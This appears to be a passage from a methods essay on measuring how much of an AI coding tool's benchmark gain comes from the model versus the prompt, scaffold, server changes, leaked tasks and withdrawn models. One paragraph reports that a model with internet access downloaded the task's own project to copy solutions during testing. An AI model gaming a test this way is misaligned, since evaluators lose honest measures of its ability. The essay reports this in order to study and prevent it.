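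Overall, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 30% chance of at least one between January and June. The risk varied greatly between companies, and the study found no changes in almost seven endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI's models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that later seemed to change. Not every detected change affects a benchmark score. One seemed to alter only how the software converted tokens into text.

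### A small test, run regularly

To find such changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to endpoints that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and asked each for one token. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and looked for unusually large jumps.

Hourly checks by this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a check based on 100 multiple-choice questions. In laboratory tests, the method could detect very small changes to a model. It works only where a service reveals token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Even a small change to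 the model can then change which token appears most often. The study used this second method on 131 endpoints.

These checks can show that something changed, but not what it was or whether it affected programming. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 24 hourly checks have about an 82% chance of never encountering it. Because the checks contact the model directly, they can't detect any of the changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026.

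An evaluator has to run the whole tool on a small, fixed set of tasks to catch these changes. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project that does this every day with the latest release of Claude Code. The September 2025 account of server faults prompted the project.

With 50 tasks and the disagreement rate from the Qwen Code study, a daily test's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The scores on two days have to differ by about 10 points to be statistically significant, while two weekly averages need to differ by only about 4. A daily test can therefore catch a serious failure quickly, but a loss of 3 points could go unnoticed for weeks.

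Since this tracker always uses the latest release, a falling score could come from either the scaffold or the model. Running a frozen release alongside it would help distinguish them: the scaffold is the likely cause if only the latest release gets worse, but if both do, the evaluator should suspect the model or its servers.

The evaluator can also count how many individual results change, since gains on some tasks may hide losses on others. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between versions $t$ and $t+1$ as the probability that they give different outcomes for the same request $x$:

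$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome from version $t$. For a coding tool, the outcome can simply be pass or fail. A drift of 12% would be unremarkable in the Qwen Code study, because identical runs there disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues made the necessary comparison for GPT-3.5 on a survey of opinions. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, whereas repeating the survey with the same version changed only 2.8% of answers in one case and 7.0% in the other.

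### Testing everything in the same week

The most reliable way to compare configurations is to run them all, including the old one, in the same week. Suppose the January configuration scored 40% in January but scores 38% when the evaluator reruns it in June, with enough runs to rule out chance. The June configuration scores 52%. The gain under June's conditions is 14 points, not 12, because something outside the evaluator's files has lowered the January configuration's score by 2 points.

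This works well if the outside change affects both configurations equally, but some faults affect only one model. In 2025, the fault that put stray characters into replies ended on 28 August for Opus 4.1 but continued until 2 September for Sonnet 4. If an evaluator had compared the two models on 30 August, the fault would have put only Sonnet 4 at a disadvantage, even if the evaluator had alternated between the models throughout the day.

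It is therefore better to spread the runs over several days and keep the daily scores. If one model suddenly gets worse partway through, the evaluator can repeat the comparison later.

### Leaked tasks

Even when all these precautions work, the evaluator can overestimate the model effect if the new model's training data included some of the test tasks or their solutions. Fixing the model's version does not remove what it learned from them, and rerunning it in the same week gives the same inflated score.

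Suppose the new model is no better at programming than the old one and would honestly solve a share $p$ of the tasks. It has also memorised the solutions to a share $\lambda$ of them. If these are no easier than the rest, its score is

$$S = p + \lambda(1-p).$$

With the January prompt, $p$ is 40%. If the new model has memorised 10% of the tasks, it scores $0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 46\%$, so memorisation could account for the whole 6-point model effect in the invented example. With the June prompt, the old model scored 43% and the new one would score 48.7%, an apparent model effect of 5.7 points. A crossed design would show a similar benefit from the new model with either prompt, which an evaluator could easily mistake for greater skill.

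Researchers have suspected for years that benchmark problems leak into training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that GPT models' success rates on programming and mathematics problems were related to each problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, and described this as strong evidence of leakage. In 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that newer models could reproduce some of the benchmark's repairs from memory.

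Models can also copy a solution during the test, which is easier to prevent. Dan and colleagues found that, with internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own project in 25. They also describe a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that blocked these ways of copying. After the repair, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed.

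Blocking the internet and removing later changes from the project's history prevent this kind of copying, but they can't remove a solution that the model has memorised. The 2026 evidence shows that memorisation happens, but not how many points it adds to a typical model upgrade. Memorisation doesn't always produce a large gain. In the study by Rudyk and colleagues, GPT-4o scored almost the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though its training data ended two years later, giving it more opportunity to see the study's open-source code.

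The best available check is to write new tasks after both models' training cutoffs, keep them private, and run both models on the old and new tasks. If the new model leads by 6 points on the old tasks but only 1 point on the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation, provided the new tasks are similar in kind and difficulty. The evaluator needs enough tasks and runs to distinguish those two leads from noise. If the new tasks become public before the next model's training cutoff, that model may have trained on them, and the evaluator will have to write another set and run the older models on it too.

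## Recording changes and comparing with versions no longer available

An evaluator can rerun an older configuration on new tasks or with a new prompt only if they know exactly what the configuration was and the old model is still available. The company that served the model may have withdrawn it.

### Two logs of the same gain

Suppose a team kept this log of the invented example:

> In January, our baseline on the usual benchmark was 40%. In June, we moved to the new model, cleaned up the prompt and made various small fixes, and the score is now 52%.

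A year later, nobody could work out from this log how much the new model contributed, even with an unlimited testing budget. The log leaves out both model versions and the wording of both prompts, and the "various small fixes" might include a longer time limit or a change to the grading.

Another team might have recorded the same two waves like this:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of runs | 12–16 January | 8–12 June |
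| Model | `atlas-3-1104` | `atlas-4-0519` |
| Prompt | `prompt-07`, full text stored | `prompt-12`, full text stored, 14 lines changed |
| Scaffold | Commit `a41f9c` | The same |
| Settings | High effort, temperature 1 | The same |
| Tools | Shell 1.4, file editor 2.0 | The same |
| Limits | 30 minutes and 100 turns per task | The same |
| Tasks and grading | 500 tasks, version 2.1 | The same |
| Runs | 8 | 8 |
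| Average score | 40% | 52% |
| Results for each task | File stored | File stored |
| Reasons for changes | | Model: its maker recommends the new version. Prompt: added a rule to run the tests, because 31 wrong repairs in January had never been tested |

This log shows that only the model and the prompt changed. A reader could also use it to run the old model with the June prompt and the new model with the January prompt, as long as both models are available. Those runs would provide the missing scores of 43% and 46%.

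The scaffold entry gives a commit, an identifier for one exact version of a program's source code. Rombaut gave a commit for each of the 13 scaffolds he examined, so readers can check his claims against the same code. He had to leave out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without its source. For a tool like that, the evaluator can record only the release number and the date.

The dates let a later reader check whether a known fault, such as the server problems of August 2025, overlapped with the runs. The results for each task stay useful for longer, because a reader can use them to make a paired comparison, or to drop a task that turns out to be flawed and recalculate both scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmarks should routinely publish such results, partly because they show where models systematically succeed or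 fail.

The recorded reasons for a prompt change help show whether the new model contributed to the better prompt, which can't be determined from the scores. Here the team added the rule because of mistakes the old model made in January, so there is little reason to credit the new model with the idea.

### What poor records cost

Teams that submit results to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard include a short file describing their system. Of the 166 submissions *Model or Scaffold?* analysed, 34 named no model and 23 used several. The names followed no standard form, so the same model could appear as both "claude-4-sonnet" and "claude-sonnet-4". To match the names, the study had to remove dates from model names and version numbers from scaffold names, which meant treating different releases as the same.

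About a third of the submissions therefore can't be tied to a single known model. Leaving them out lowered the scaffold's estimated share of the variance from 38% to 24%. Some of that drop may come from the change in the mix of systems, but the estimate differs considerably depending on how the analyst handles incomplete records.

Two further submissions had task-level files that contradicted their reported scores. One reported 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. The other reported 52.8%, but its file marked 89.8% of tasks as unsolved. Including these two files would have made the estimated variance between particular pairs of model and scaffold more than five times as large. The contradictions were detectable only because those teams had also reported a total score. Another 127 submissions gave no total, so nobody can check them this way.

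### Two disclosure standards

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. Its seven parts cover execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under scheduling, for example, developers state when the scaffold stops, when it retries and whether it can return to an earlier state.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), written by 22 researchers, has a wider scope. The current version contains eight guidelines and separates what researchers must report from what they should report.

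| What a later reader needs | Harness Card | Software engineering guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Not included | Required |
| Full text of prompts | Not included | Required, unless confidential |
| How the scaffold handles history, errors and retries | Detailed list | General description required |
| Time and step limits | Included | Not listed separately |
| Settings left at their defaults | Not included | Recommended |
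| Repeated runs | Not included | Recommended, with a reason for the number |
| Logs of each session | States which logs exist | Publication recommended |
| Reasons for changes | Not included | Suggested for prompts |

The card is better for comparing two scaffolds, and the guidelines for reconstructing everything else. An evaluator needs both, as Zhang and colleagues' own experiment shows. They published about 20 settings for each scaffold but identified the models only by names such as "GPT-5.4" and left most model settings at the companies' defaults. If a company later changed its default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, a reader could not tell from this record which level the experiment used.

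Researchers often fall short of the guidelines. The guidelines cite a survey by Cao and colleagues of 572 code benchmarks, 64% of which reported results from a single pass without controlling for randomness. When makers of commercial tools keep their system prompts secret, the guidelines advise recording the tool's version and the date of use, which at least lets someone match the result to the prompt if it becomes public later.

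Neither standard requires a list of everything that changed since the last wave, but an evaluator with complete records of both waves can produce one by comparing them line by line.

### Why a complete record is not enough

A record of changes shows which ones came before a gain, but not which ones caused it. The published list for Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows about 15 differences between the minimal and improved scaffolds, including clearer error messages and a more tolerant parser. The average score rose by almost 5 points with the improved scaffold. Any one of these changes could have produced most of that gain, and some may have lowered the score. The researchers also propose log-based measures, such as how often a tool recovers from an error, but accept that linking these to parts of the scaffold would be "descriptive comovement, not causal".

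Changing one thing at a time and testing after each change, as is usually advised, avoids having to separate the effects later. But the credit each change gets still depends on the order of the changes, and small changes take many runs to test separately. Suppose a team makes ten edits to a prompt, each worth 1 point. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting the effect of each edit takes 36 runs of each of 11 versions, or 396 runs. Detecting the combined 10-point gain takes one run before the edits and one after.

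Making several changes together and separating their effects afterwards can also take fewer runs when the changes are large. Suppose a team replaces the model, the prompt and the scaffold, and wants to detect an effect of 2 points from each. Testing after every change takes nine runs of each of four configurations, or 36 runs. Testing all eight combinations of old and new components three times each takes 24, because every run helps to measure all three effects. Each effect is the difference in mean score between the 12 runs with the change and the 12 without it, averaged over the other two changes. The same runs also give some information about how the changes interact.

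This works only if the team can still undo each change separately, so the team should record each one as a separate entry with the reason for it, even when they all ship on the same day. For small edits that nobody plans to remove, the team can reasonably test the batch as a whole and not estimate the effect of each edit.

Changes to the test itself can also make results hard to compare. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tracked reading in American schools since 1971. In 1987, officials compiling the 1986 results found large, unexplained declines among 9- and 17-year-olds compared with 1984. They held back the results and tested students again in 1988 to see whether the declines were real. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) investigated the declines in a 257-page report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. The report concluded that the declines probably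 arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context, according to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The cause was still not fully understood, and NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its report on trends.

The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". Zwick (1992) writes that NAEP afterwards became much more cautious about seemingly minor changes. An evaluator of coding tools can be less strict, since rerunning a stored configuration is far easier than finding new samples of schoolchildren. Even so, it is sensible to avoid changing the tasks, limits or grading in the same wave as the tool unless some configuration runs under both the old and new conditions.

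### When the old model is gone

Companies withdraw models regularly. Verint, which uses language models in more than a dozen products, has had to replace those models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. In an evaluation repeated every six months, a model might last only two or three waves.

An evaluator can identify a withdrawn model from a good record but can't run it again. OpenAI, for example, provides a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the setup behind a reply. As the guidelines point out, an evaluator can use it to detect a change but not to request the earlier setup.

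Suppose the old model in the invented example disappeared in May. The evaluator still has January's score of 40% and can run the new model with both prompts, which gives 46% and 52%. Only the old model's score with the June prompt is missing. Call it $x$. The interaction is then

$$I = 52 - 46 - x + 40 = 46 - x,$$

and the model's share, averaged over both orders, is

$$\frac{(46 - 40) + (52 - x)}{2} = \frac{58 - x}{2}.$$

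If the June prompt would not have changed the old model's score, $x$ is 40 and the model's share is 9 points. If it would have helped the old model as much as it helped the new one, $x$ is 46 and the share is 6 points. An evaluator who assumes the truth lies between these cases can attribute 6 to 9 of the 12 points to the model. That range may be precise enough, but the assumption could be wrong, because a prompt can also lower a model's score or help an older model more than a newer one.

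If the evaluator repairs the grading software in June, it can use stored session logs to regrade the old model's January answers. But it can't use the logs to determine how the old model would have scored with a different prompt, because the model would have taken different steps.

### Overlap waves

A team that gets notice of a withdrawal can hold an overlap wave, running both the old and new configurations while both are available. Suppose the team does this in April, using the prompt it has by then.

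| | January prompt | April prompt | June prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40 | 42 | Unavailable |
| **New model** | 46 | 49 | 52 |

The team can now split the gain into measured steps. The first round of prompt changes added 2 points with the old model, replacing the model in April added 7, and the later prompt changes added 3. The interaction between the new model and the prompt changes made up to April was 1 point (49 − 46 − 42 + 40). The only thing the team can't know is how the prompt changes made after April would have affected the old model's score.

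Verint tested its old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and the possible replacements on the same questions before Haiku was withdrawn. This gave it a sound estimate of how much each new model would improve results with the old prompt. But the paper describes trying the adapted prompts only on the replacements. Running them on Haiku too would have shown whether they were better in general or only suited the new models, and that test can't be run once Haiku is gone.

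Long-running school tests have used overlaps for the same purpose. The *2004 Bridge Study* from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, describes a major revision of NAEP's long-term tests. The agency replaced outdated material, changed the procedures and admitted students who needed special arrangements. In 2004 it randomly assigned students to the revised test or the original one, which repeated the 1999 version. Results from the original test continued the old series, and those from the revised test began a new one.

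Scores on the revised test were lower for 9-year-olds. NCES attributes the differences between the two tests entirely to the newly admitted students. Random assignment alone can't show that, because the revised test differed in several other ways, but it measures the total difference, which the agency needed to join the two series.

When NAEP moved its mathematics test from paper to tablets in 2017, it gave some students the complete 2015 paper test. It first compared the paper results from 2015 and 2017 to measure the change in performance, then matched the 2017 tablet results to the 2017 paper results. When a new version of a benchmark comes out, an evaluator can similarly run the same configurations on both versions in the same week. Unlike NAEP, the evaluator doesn't need two groups, because running a model on one version doesn't affect its results on the other.

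An evaluator connecting two benchmark versions needs to run several configurations, from weak to strong, on both versions to see how the score difference changes with ability. Fable 5's score fell by 50 points between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0. Subtracting 50 points from every old score would give a tool that had scored 40% a score of −10%. NAEP also checked whether its link gave fair comparisons for separate groups of students, states and districts.

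Small errors build up over a long series. With four runs of each configuration and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the model effect measured in one overlap wave has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The sum of six successive upgrade effects has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

### An open model as an anchor

School tests can also be linked through an anchor test, a set of questions that every group answers. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) explains that this accounts for differences in ability between groups that took different versions. An evaluation of coding tools can use an open-weight model in a similar way. The evaluator downloads the model, stores it with a checksum (a code that reveals whether a file has changed), and runs it in every wave. No company can withdraw or quietly update this copy, which is one reason the guidelines recommend including an open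 model in studies of commercial ones.

If an anchor model scores 30% with January's prompt and scaffold in both January and June, the tasks and grading have probably not become easier. The evaluator can then place more trust in the old model's stored score of 40%, although this check would not detect a fault in the servers that ran the old model in January.

The evaluator can also use the anchor to estimate the missing score. Suppose the anchor's score rises from 30% to 33% with the June prompt. If the prompt would have helped the old model by the same amount, $x$ is 43.

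That assumption can fail badly. In Shepard and Albrecht's study of notes for coding agents, an evaluator using Qwen3.5 as the anchor would have predicted that Nemotron 3 Nano would score 35.9% with Qwen's notes, but it scored 13.2%. The two models were similar in size and in their scores without notes, so choosing an anchor of similar ability does not guarantee an accurate prediction.

Two or three anchors from different companies are much safer than one, because if their scores change differently, the prompt's effect probably depends on the model. While the old model is still available, the evaluator can try a few prompt changes on it and on the possible anchors, then keep the anchors that respond most like the old model. Open models often lag behind the best commercial ones and need expensive hardware, but an anchor only has to solve enough tasks, and fail enough, for its score to move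 in either direction.

### Predicting the missing score

If nobody ran an overlap wave or kept an anchor, evaluators can only predict the missing score from other results. *Model or Scaffold?* tested this for models and scaffolds by hiding results from its statistical method and measuring how closely the method predicted them. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| What the method had seen in other runs | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
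|---|---|---|
| The model and the scaffold, but never together on SWE-bench Verified | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Only the model or only the scaffold | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

The elaborate method improved little on simply using the average score of the same model's other runs, which gave errors of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

In the invented example, errors of 4 to 7 points are too large for the prediction to be useful. If the evaluator predicts that $x$ is 43 and could be wrong by up to 7.4 points in either direction, the interaction could be anywhere from −4 to 10 points, and the model's averaged share anywhere from 4 to 11 of the 12 points. Even an error of 4.1 points leaves the sign of the interaction uncertain.

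These are also only average errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval would extend about 10 points either side of a prediction on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about 18 on SWE-bench Verified. Prediction can't establish an interaction smaller than that. The intervals for the model's averaged share are half as wide, about 5 and 9 points either side, because an error in $x$ affects only one of the two orders.

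Predictions are also least reliable when the model and scaffold interact strongly, which is when the missing score matters most. In the study's simulated leaderboards, predictions for untested pairs were off by about 5 points when these interactions were small and by 14 to 15 points when they were large. Running more of the possible pairs reduced the error, but adding tasks hardly helped.

Poor records also make predictions worse. Some hidden results on SWE-bench Verified came from a model and scaffold whose names had already appeared together. The method's predictions for these were off by only 4.6 points on average, but its 95% intervals contained the true ability just 58% of the time. Submissions with the same labels differed in ways the labels didn't record, such as newer scaffold versions or extra attempts. An evaluator comparing successive releases of one coding tool would face the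 same difficulty. The study has no data on separate changes to the prompt.

Running a short test of the old model before it disappears is more worthwhile. The same study tried adaptive testing, which chooses each new task to match the ability estimated from the results so far. After 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the estimated score differed from the full 500-task score by an average of 3.2 points, less than half the error of predicting an untested pair. The method needs task difficulty estimates, which the public leaderboard can supply. A team with only a few days' notice could run the old model with its latest prompt on 25 well-chosen tasks, or on all 500 if it has the resources.
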